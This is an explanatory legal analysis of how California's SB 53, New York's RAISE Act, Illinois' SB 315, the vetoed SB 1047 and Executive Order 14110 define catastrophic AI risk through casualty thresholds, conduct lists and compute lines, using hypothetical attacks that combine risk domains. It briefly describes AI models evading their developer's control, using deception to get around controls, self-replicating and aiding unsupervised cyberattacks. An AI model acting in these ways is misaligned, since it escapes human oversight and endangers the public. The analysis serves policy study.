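# Laws that define catastrophic AI risk by casualties or damage, and what they require for harms that combine several risk domains

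## Harm thresholds, risk domains and combined pathways

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these rules define a catastrophe by its size, using a cutoff called a harm threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers mostly test their models for one kind of danger at a time, with separate teams looking at biological weapons, hacking, and whether the model might escape its operators' control. A model could pass every one of these tests and still contribute to a disaster that exceeds the legal threshold.

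Suppose a small group wants to release a toxic gas in a crowded building. One member has some training in chemistry but keeps failing at one stage of the work, and an AI model helps him past it. The model also helps another member find a known flaw in the outdated software of the building's networked gas alarm, and she switches the alarm off. Before the developer released the model, its chemistry team had found that the model gave a little help to people who already knew a good deal, and its security team had found that the model could break into old, unpatched software but not into well-defended systems. Neither result worried anyone. The gas spreads, no alarm sounds, and 80 people die.

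Chemical weapons and hacking are two risk domains, categories of danger that a developer assesses separately. For each domain, the assessors use a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. They also set a capability threshold, the level of ability in that domain at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. The AI model in the example had a sub-threshold capability in both domains, meaning its abilities were below the threshold in each. It still gave the group uplift, which is the amount the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful step. If the chemist had a 10% chance of succeeding alone and a 15% chance with the model, his uplift would be five percentage points. A combined pathway is the chain of steps by which help in both domains leads to the same harm, in this case the 80 deaths.

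A capability threshold can account for such a chain. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how a developer could derive one properly. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, maps the pathways from the model to the harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. The threshold therefore depends on which pathways the developer includes. If the chemistry team maps only attacks in which the alarm works and most people get out, it will tolerate more chemical ability than if it also maps attacks in which the model helps disable the alarm.

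### Ability, conduct and harm

A law can define dangerous models by what they can do, what they actually do, or how much harm results. Most of the laws below combine these criteria.

Executive Order 14110 based a reporting requirement on what an AI model could do, whether or not it had caused any harm. President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It required companies to report to the federal government on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing. The official text in the Federal Register (2023) defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) that performs at a high level on seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It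 gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

The definition also contains the phrase "any combination of those matters", which refers to the interests at risk: security, national economic security, and national public health or safety. The phrase comes before the three examples, so it does not refer to combinations of risk domains, such as weapons chemistry and hacking. A task that endangers both public health and the economy is a combination in this sense, and a single biological weapon could do that without involving a second domain.

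On the most natural reading, the order does not cover the model in the example. The words "such as by" make its list of examples open, so one could try to describe the whole gas attack as a single dangerous "task". But the order still requires high levels of performance, and the model was mediocre at both halves of the attack. The order's reporting duty also allowed companies to treat risks separately. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to include the results of any adversarial tests they had run on biological weapons, on software vulnerabilities, on the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. A company could address each of these topics without considering what two of them might do together.

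A definition by conduct is based on what the model does, such as helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. A law has a conduct list if it counts deaths only when the model has behaved in one of several named ways. Conduct can also matter without any casualties. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

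A purely harm-based definition would depend only on whether the model contributed and how severe the result was. None of the laws here uses such a definition. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 came closest, with a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity.

Even a pure harm threshold would measure only part of risk. Koessler and colleagues treat risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, and they point to industries where regulators quantify both. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The AI laws in California and New York set a number only for severity. They require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", so a developer has to judge for itself how probable the specified number of deaths must be.

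### The claim and the rival view

A harm threshold appeals to people worried about combined pathways because it seems to apply regardless of risk domain. The example involves 80 deaths whether they are attributed to the chemistry or to the silent alarm, and either way the total exceeds a legal threshold of 50 casualties. A developer that must assess its model against that threshold would therefore need to do more than test each domain separately, because reassuring results for chemistry and hacking do not together give an estimate of the chance that more than 50 people die.

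This claim holds only if the law's definition of catastrophic risk counts casualties however they are caused, and the law requires developers to assess that risk beforehand. A law that required only a report after the deaths would give a developer much less reason to look for combinations of risk domains.

The rival view is an objection to the first condition. Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, a death counts only if it results from an incident in which the model did something on a list of specified conduct, and the items on that list are much like the domains that developers already test. On this view, the law therefore still works by domain. A developer that tests for each item in turn has complied, and the casualty figure only determines which outcomes are serious enough to matter.

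Drafters seem to favor this structure. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. If that summary is exact, the gas attack would be hard to cover because chemical weapons are not among the named sources. Someone would have to trace the risk to the smaller part of the plot, the cyberattack on the alarm.

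A conduct list could be read in two ways. One listed act by the model might be enough for all the resulting deaths to count, including those that depended on help from another domain. Or each item on the list might have to be assessed separately. Much of the claim holds under the first reading, but that reading doesn't cover a pathway in which the model never does anything on the list.

### The laws in outline

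California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Crowell & Moring, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, 2024). He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

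New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, first signed in December 2025, originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's "catastrophic risk" and its threshold of more than 50 people, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The 80 deaths in the gas attack, taken alone, would have fallen short of the original casualty threshold but exceed the new one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois' SB 315 "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

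| Law | Status | In force | Defined term | Harm threshold | Compute line (training operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Rescinded January 20, 2025 | October 30, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | None | Over 10^26; over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Never | Critical harm | Mass casualties (no number given) or at least $500 million in damage | Over 10^26, and training cost over $100 million |
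| EU AI Act | In force | August 2, 2025, for duties on general-purpose models | Systemic risk | No number | Over 10^25 |
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Over 10^26 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Over 10^26 |
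| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; many duties from 2028 | Catastrophic risk | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Over 10^26 |

The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois dates come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Congress could still override the state laws in the table. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In November 2026, one of its two sponsors was reworking it to displace only the less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech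 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Why computing power decides who is covered

A harm threshold describes the outcome that lawmakers fear, but a company cannot use it to determine in advance whether the law applies to it. The laws settle that question with the measure in the last column of the table, compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.

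Compute thresholds are measured in operations. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, which stores a value as a whole number multiplied by a power of a fixed base. In base ten, 6.25 is 625 × 10^-2, though computers normally use base two. A floating-point operation is one calculation with such numbers, such as a multiplication, and an integer operation is the same thing with whole numbers. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 28 hours.

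Lawmakers would presumably rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A company can estimate its compute before training starts. Koessler and colleagues call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls the thresholds simple and clean but imprecise. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses a sharper objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who doubts that training compute tracks risk and expects fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly.

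California's law partly addresses the second worry. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute meets both criteria well. The statute also counts compute from the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Among the covered companies, only those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

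Compute thresholds make almost no distinction between risk domains, since an operation used to train on chemistry papers counts the same as one used to train on computer code. The exception in the table is the executive order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. None of the three state laws has an equivalent.

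A compute threshold can also exclude a harmful model. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and further legislation may then be necessary. Suppose the developer in the gas attack had trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act would class it as a model with systemic risk, but the frontier-model duties in California, New York and Illinois would not apply to it, even after 80 deaths.

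## How to read SB 53 and the laws that copy it

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

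- (A) giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- (C) evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk meets the definition only if it reaches the harm threshold and fully satisfies at least one item on the conduct list. When a risk combines several domains, small contributions to the harm from each domain count together toward the threshold, but partly satisfying two items on the list does not count as satisfying one.

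### The risk and the developer's share in it

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary usage, a risk can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it, so a developer could not excuse itself by saying it never looked for combinations of risk domains. A published paper or a test result describing the pathway to harm would be good evidence that a careful developer could have anticipated it. "Material" is harder to interpret because the statute gives no probability threshold. Two developers could estimate the same 1-in-10,000 chance of a mass poisoning and disagree about whether the risk is material. However, a mistaken public statement about catastrophic risk does not violate SB 53 if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

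Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, criticized this vagueness while the bill was before the Assembly. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood on September 2, reprints the association's argument that the definition was "vague and overreaching". The association objected to the phrase "materially likely", which appears in neither the July definition nor the final one. But its complaint that the standard leaves room for subjective interpretation applies just as well to "material".

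A developer can contribute to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Storage matters because thieves could steal a model that its developer never released. The developer's contribution must be material, but it need not be the main cause, so a harm can meet the definition even if the people who planned the attack bear most of the blame.

The statute also does not split this contribution by risk domain. In the gas attack, the model's help with the chemistry and its help with the alarm both count toward what the developer's deployment contributed to the 80 deaths. Each might look minor alone, but together they could be material.

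The incident must involve "a frontier model" doing a listed act, but the text does not specify that this must be the model whose developer is assessing the risk. Most readers will assume that it is, but read literally, the definition could cover an incident in which one company's model escaped control while another company's model supplied material help. The company whose model only helped would then have to consider what other companies' models might do.

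### Counting casualties and damage

The casualty threshold is "more than 50", so at least 51 casualties are needed to meet it. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The statute does not define a serious injury. It also has no rule for combining casualties with property damage, so an incident with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold.

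Property can be tangible or intangible, which suggests that destroyed data and stolen bank balances count as well as burned buildings. Section 22757.16, near the end of the chapter, excludes the loss of value of equity. Suppose a cyberattack destroys $200 million worth of a bank's systems and data, and the bank's market value falls by $5 billion on the news. Only the $200 million counts, and the attack falls well short of the threshold unless it also injures people. Without this provision, almost any bad news about a large listed company could produce a billion-dollar loss.

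### The three kinds of conduct

The connecting words are "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". "Any" means one listed act is enough, and "involving" does not require that act to have caused every death in the incident.

Item A depends on what "expert-level" means, and the statute does not define that either. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that everything on the list would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. It contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model that can synthesize the information and guide the user in making a previously unknown pathogen. On this account, help is expert-level if the user would otherwise have needed an expert.

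That test applies to the help the model gives in the incident, which may be better than its average performance. A model with mediocre chemistry scores might still solve the one problem that was stopping a user. The chemist in the gas attack kept failing at a single stage, so item A could depend on how hard that stage was, whatever the developer's chemistry team had concluded about the model in general.

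Item A applies only to certain kinds of weapon, but it doesn't limit the kind of help. For example, reprogramming a building's ventilation to spread gas faster helps release a chemical weapon, though a developer would probably test for it under cybersecurity. Item A by itself therefore covers some pathways that combine risk domains, provided the help is expert-level, even when a human directs the model at every step.

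Item B covers a wider range of acts, but only when no human is meaningfully involved. That condition applies to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. A hacker who chooses the target and approves each step is supervising the model, so the attack falls outside item B however much the model helped. If he gives the model one instruction and leaves it to run unattended, lawyers could argue about whether the instruction was a meaningful "intervention".

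A model's conduct counts as one of the crimes in item B if it would be that crime had a human done it. Murder and theft depend partly on what a person intended, and the statute gives no guidance on how to apply that requirement to a model. If a model running a chemical plant without supervision opened the wrong valve because of a software fault and 60 workers died, the incident would meet the death threshold but involve no listed conduct. The model would not have helped with a weapon, attacked a computer, or evaded anyone's control, since the company put it in charge of the valves. A human operator who made the same mistake would normally face a charge of manslaughter at most, which is not on the list.

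Item B cuts across the usual risk domains. It covers hacking, fraud and physical violence as alternatives, though developers might assess them separately. An unsupervised model that extorts money from a hospital by attacking its computers would satisfy item B through both the cyberattack and the extortion.

Item C is not limited to any risk domain. Once a model has evaded the control of its developer or user, every casualty in the incident can count toward the threshold, whether the model went on to use chemistry, hacking or persuasion. The model does not have to be especially good at any of them. Chamber of Progress also objected to this breadth. The association called evasion of control a highly abstract risk and warned that companies might be investigated for what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done.

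Item C is broad, but it applies only when the model itself evades its developer's control. When someone uses a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its developer's restrictions), it is more natural to say that the user has evaded that control. If every jailbreak counted, item C would cover a great deal of ordinary misuse and make items A and B nearly redundant. Theft of a model also seems to fall outside item C. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents names unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) separately from loss of control, which suggests that the drafters saw them as different events.

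### What the exclusions remove

The most important exclusion for combined pathways covers public information. A risk does not count if it comes from information in the model's output that the public could also get, in "a substantially similar form", without using a foundation model. In the gas attack, the flaw in the alarm's software was already known. If a public database described it, the developer could argue that the exclusion covers the model's help with the alarm.

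It is unclear whether the exclusion for publicly available information applies to each piece of information or to the whole output. A plan might consist entirely of published facts about chemistry, ventilation and alarm systems that nobody had put together before. The exclusion would cover every fact checked separately, but not the plan as a whole, because nothing substantially similar was available. The committee's contrast between a search engine and a model that synthesizes what it finds supports checking the whole plan. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that runs a published attack against a real alarm system has done more than output information, even if all the code was public.

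Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as lawful military use of a model. The last one covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. Models that take actions almost always do so through other software, and harm caused this way still falls within the definition if the model materially contributed to it.

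### When two partial contributions meet no item

The gas attack shows the gap in this definition. The 80 deaths exceed the threshold, and the model's help with both parts of the plot could well be a material contribution. But item A fails if the help with the chemistry was less than expert-level. Item B fails because a member of the group switched off the alarm herself, and item C fails because the model stayed under its user's control throughout. The model's conduct partly met items A and B, but the definition requires at least one item to be met in full.

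Suppose instead that the group gives the model access to the building's network, and the model finds and disables the alarm without supervision. Item B is then satisfied, and all 80 deaths count, including those that depended on the chemistry, even though the number of deaths and the quality of the model's chemistry are the same as before.

The wording favors counting all the deaths that result from an incident, even if only one of the acts involved is listed, because it sets a single total for the whole incident and requires only that the incident involve a listed act. A developer that finds its model capable of an unsupervised cyberattack therefore has to consider what the attack could do in combination with everything else the model might contribute. Testing for hacking alone can show that a listed act is possible, but not how many people would be hurt.

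Even if all of this is true, assessing risk one domain at a time can still be defended. The number of casualties matters only once a developer has established that at least one item could be met, and it can check the items one at a time. If every item is clearly negative, the developer has no risks left to combine. SB 53 counts harm across domains, but its entry condition looks much more like a list of domains.

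Section 5 of the act helps the broader reading by providing that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The act's findings describe catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions. A court could therefore read "involving" and "expert-level" broadly, but it would find it much harder to add a fourth item to the list of three.

Courts may get few chances to interpret the definition of catastrophic risk, because only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties. An employee who suffers retaliation for raising concerns can also sue, and a judge could then have to decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower provisions, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, repeat the main definition except that they say "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore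 raise concerns about one of its smaller models, which the publication duties do not cover.

The state's annual review won't necessarily revisit these questions, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to act on its own initiative to change the figure of 50 or add an item to the conduct list.

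### How the definition changed in 2025

Earlier versions of Senator Scott Wiener's bill were broader in some respects than the law it became, and narrower in others. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis with the same title, was written for a hearing on July 16 and describes the text of July 8. That version used a separate term, "dangerous capability", for a model's capacity to do any of four things.

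| Element | Bill on July 8, 2025 | Final statute |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting lost equity value |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Link to the model | The event involves a dangerous capability | The event involves a model doing a listed act |
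| Weapons | Capacity to give expert-level help | Giving expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Capacity to conduct or assist in one | Carrying one out with no meaningful human involvement |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human involvement |
| Control | Capacity to evade developer or user | Evading developer or user |

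In July, Wiener and the committee agreed on amendments that lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The committee discussed several of the other amendments at length, including a revenue test for developers and independent audits, but did not explain the lower figure.

The structure changed later. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records further amendments on September 2 and September 5. In CalMatters' transcript of the September 11 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explains that the bill had returned because the Assembly had substantially amended it since July. By then the drafters had merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee's September analysis lists this merger among the ways the drafters had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, along with the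 new exclusions for public information, lost equity value and lawful federal activity. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day.

The final text dropped the word "assist", which was the most important loss for combined pathways. The July wording on cyberattacks applied if the event involved a model's capacity to assist in one, even if a human did the hacking. The final text moved cyberattacks into the same item as the other crimes and applied a stricter version of that item's autonomy condition to all of them. If the drafters had kept the July wording on cyberattacks and still lowered the threshold to 50, the definition would very probably have covered the gas attack, since the model helped someone break into the alarm system and 80 people died. The actual July 8 text would have excluded the attack for a different reason,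 because 80 deaths is below its threshold of 100.

But merging the two definitions also made it easier to cover harms that combine capabilities. The July amendments would have required developers to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities or for catastrophic risk, with room for different tiers for different capabilities, which would have encouraged developers to assess each capability separately. The final statute refers only to thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so a developer has to relate its capability thresholds to the harm. That wording more easily covers two modest capabilities that could together cause more than 50 casualties, provided that a listed act is involved.

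Defining the risk by what a model does, rather than by what it can do, makes less difference than it might seem, because a risk exists before anything has happened. A developer still has to consider what its model might foreseeably do in an incident, and will usually do that by testing what the model can do.

### Common misreadings

Published summaries often get the definition slightly wrong. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's guide to the bill for the news organization CalMatters, gives the casualty figure as "50 or more", as does Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The correct figure is more than 50. In places, even the committee's analyses mention only deaths and leave out serious injuries, which is a larger error because an attack may injure many more people than it kills.

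Mistakes about the conduct list have greater consequences. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm alert, states the harm threshold and then introduces the listed conduct as "scenarios such as" help with weapons. Read literally, that wording would mean that items A to C are examples, and that any incident with more than 50 casualties qualifies if the model contributed materially. The definition would then be very close to a pure harm threshold and would clearly cover the gas attack.

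Wharton's summary makes the opposite mistake. It lists expert-level assistance as an alternative to the casualty threshold, so by its definition a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon would present a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could injure only five people.

The statute requires both the harm and the conduct. According to the committee's September analysis, the harm "must arise from a single incident" in which the model does one of the listed things. A developer relying on Goodwin's phrasing would assess more pathways than the law requires, which does no harm to safety, but an advocate might wrongly believe that the law already covers those extra pathways.

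### The copies in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. Its casualty threshold was 100 or more, and the harm had to come from specific kinds of model conduct, which Cooley describes as autonomous conduct or conduct related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The March 2026 amendment that brought California's definition into New York's law also specified that the harm must come from a single incident and revised the conduct list, which now expressly includes evading the control of the developer or user. The lower casualty threshold makes the law broader, but the single-incident requirement makes it harder to include a year-long series of smaller attacks by the same group, even if total casualties are well over 100.

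The definition also has less legal effect in New York than it once did. The original act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A dispute about whether the definition covered a pathway combining several risk domains could therefore have determined whether the developer was allowed to release the model. The amendment removed the prohibition, and the definition now mainly determines what developers have to assess, publish and report.

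A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify the open questions, because it has broad authority to make rules implementing the state's act, including rules on additional reporting or publication. Cooley notes that California's law gives no similar authority to the agency that administers it. The New York office could, for example, try to require developers to report how they assess pathways that cross risk domains. It could not easily remove the conduct list, which is part of the statute.

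Illinois' SB 315 uses nearly the same definition, so the reading above should also apply there, including the gap for partial contributions. A pathway that falls outside one state's definition will usually fall outside the other two, so the three laws offer less protection against an omission than three independently written laws might.

A federal law such as the FRONTIER Act could displace all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Small changes in the federal definition's wording would then matter a great deal. For harms that combine several risk domains, the points to check are whether helping a human attacker is enough to meet the definition, how independently the model has to act, whether the harm must come from a single incident, and whether the list of covered conduct ends with a catch-all clause.

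### Harm that builds up over many incidents

A separate objection to the words "single incident" is that a model could contribute to far more than 50 deaths without contributing to more than 50 in any one incident. If 30 unrelated people each used a model to plan a poisoning that killed two victims, 60 people would die, but no incident would come near the threshold. Similarly, 40,000 frauds of $50,000 each would add up to $2 billion, but each would fall far below SB 53's threshold for damage.

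The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive existential risks from AI, in which a single overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Laws built around a single incident suit decisive risks. In an accumulative catastrophe, they might still cover the final shock if a model did something on the conduct list, but not the years of damage that made the shock so destructive.

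The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed risks from society's wide reliance on a few frontier models, including the chance that one shared flaw could cause failures across healthcare or finance. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers few such harms. Failures in hundreds of hospitals over several months might not count as a single incident, and a flaw alone is not on the definition's list of conduct.

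Supporters of the single-incident rule can reply that it keeps the developer's duty workable. Suppose that 200 million people use a model, and that its mistakes contribute to one death a year for every 2 million users, perhaps through bad medical advice. If all 100 deaths a year counted together, the model would pass a threshold of 50 in just over six months. So might any sufficiently popular product, which means the threshold would partly measure popularity. A bounded event gives the developer something specific to model in advance and investigators something specific to examine afterward. The rule also fits the committee's aim, stated in July, of a regime in which "only the most dire situations are captured".

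This reply is a good argument against adding up unrelated mistakes, but a much weaker one against adding up deaths from a coordinated campaign. If one group releases gas in six train stations over six weeks and kills 20 people each time, all 120 deaths result from the same plan by the same people. A developer could model that campaign almost as easily as a single attack. The July 8 text was a workable middle position. It would have allowed the deaths to count together, because it covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as an incident. The drafters dropped that language, so under the final text someone would have to argue that the six attacks were one incident.

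The harm has to arise from a single incident, but the deaths do not have to happen at the same time. If someone releases a pathogen once and people die from it over the next year, all the deaths arise from one release. Computer attacks are harder to classify. A self-spreading program that disables equipment in 300 hospitals could be one incident because it was launched once, or 300 because each hospital had its own failure. The statute does not define "incident", though liberal construction would favor treating the launch as the incident.

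The more sensible reading is that an incident also includes the preparation that led to it, even if that took months. Item A covers help with creating a weapon, which normally happens well before anyone releases it. If the incident included only the day of the attack, that help would fall outside it, and the reference to creation would be almost useless. On the broader reading, a group could get help with chemistry in March and with an alarm in June, release the gas in July, and still have carried out a single incident. The single-incident rule excludes some campaigns, but it does not exclude a combined pathway merely because its steps took place months apart.

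## What the catch-all clause in SB 1047 would have covered

SB 53's conduct list stops after three items. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier, had a fourth. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed that August, defines a "critical harm" as any of the following, if a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds caused or materially enabled it:

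- (A) the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- (B) mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducts a cyberattack "or series of cyberattacks" or gives precise instructions for one;
- (C) mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and causes death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
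- (D) "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to items A to C.

Item A specified a result but no standard for the quality of the model's help, so the gas attack would probably have counted under item A alone if 80 deaths amount to "mass casualties", which the bill never defines. Item B applied even when a human did the hacking, provided the model supplied precise instructions. But the target had to be critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. Item C included recklessness and gross negligence, so it could have covered some fatal accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

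Three exclusions applied to all four items. The first was for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. This was narrower than the exclusion in SB 53, which covers public information whether or not an ordinary person could find it. For example, a technique described only in a specialist archive might count as public but still be out of an ordinary person's reach. The second exclusion, like one in SB 53, was for harm from a model in combination with other software, which the bill specified included other models. Finally, as in SB 53, harm was excluded unless the developer's own work with the model contributed materially to it.

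### Why item D was the most open to combined pathways

Item D covers any grave harm to public safety and security that is about as severe as the harms in the other items. Unlike items B and C, it does not depend on what the model does or how.

Suppose a group plans to bomb a crowded festival with ordinary explosives. A model helps them make the bomb more powerful. It also clones the voice of the festival's head of security, and the group uses the fake voice to direct the crowd toward the bomb. The explosion kills 120 people. Item A does not apply because the weapon is conventional, item B because nobody attacked a computer system, and item C because people directed every step. Only item D could cover the deaths. The model's help could come from two domains and be modest in each, so long as its overall contribution was material.

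Item D could also cover weapons attacks that caused great damage but few casualties. Suppose a radiological device contaminates a port, killing three people and requiring a $2 billion cleanup. Item A would not cover this attack because it counts only mass casualties, but item D could, because the damage is four times the $500 million that items B and C require for cyberattacks and crimes. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, summarizes the bill as if that threshold also applied to weapons, but item A has no damage threshold.

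Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 did not limit critical harm to a single incident. Item B expressly included a series of cyberattacks, and nothing in item D would have prevented a court from considering the total harm from a coordinated campaign.

### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The catch-all clause was in the bill by the spring of 2024, but the rest of the definition worked differently then. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version, describes a test based on "hazardous capability". A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable a listed harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to a covered model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model.

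In June, the bill's focus shifted from capability to harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the proposed amendments, explains that the definitions of "critical harm" and "hazardous capability" had become circular. "Critical harm" was defined by reference to "hazardous capability", which meant the capability to enable one of the harms on a list.

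| Element | March 20 version | June 18 proposal | Bill as passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Link to the model | Harm significantly more difficult without a covered model | Model caused or enabled the harm | Model caused or materially enabled the harm |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million in damage | Mass casualties or $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Same scale; model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
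| Autonomous conduct | $500 million in damage from conduct that would be criminal | Mass casualties or $500 million from a serious or violent felony | Same scale; limited oversight, and a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Catch-all clause | Other comparably severe threats | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Same as June |
| Developer's standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or use safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

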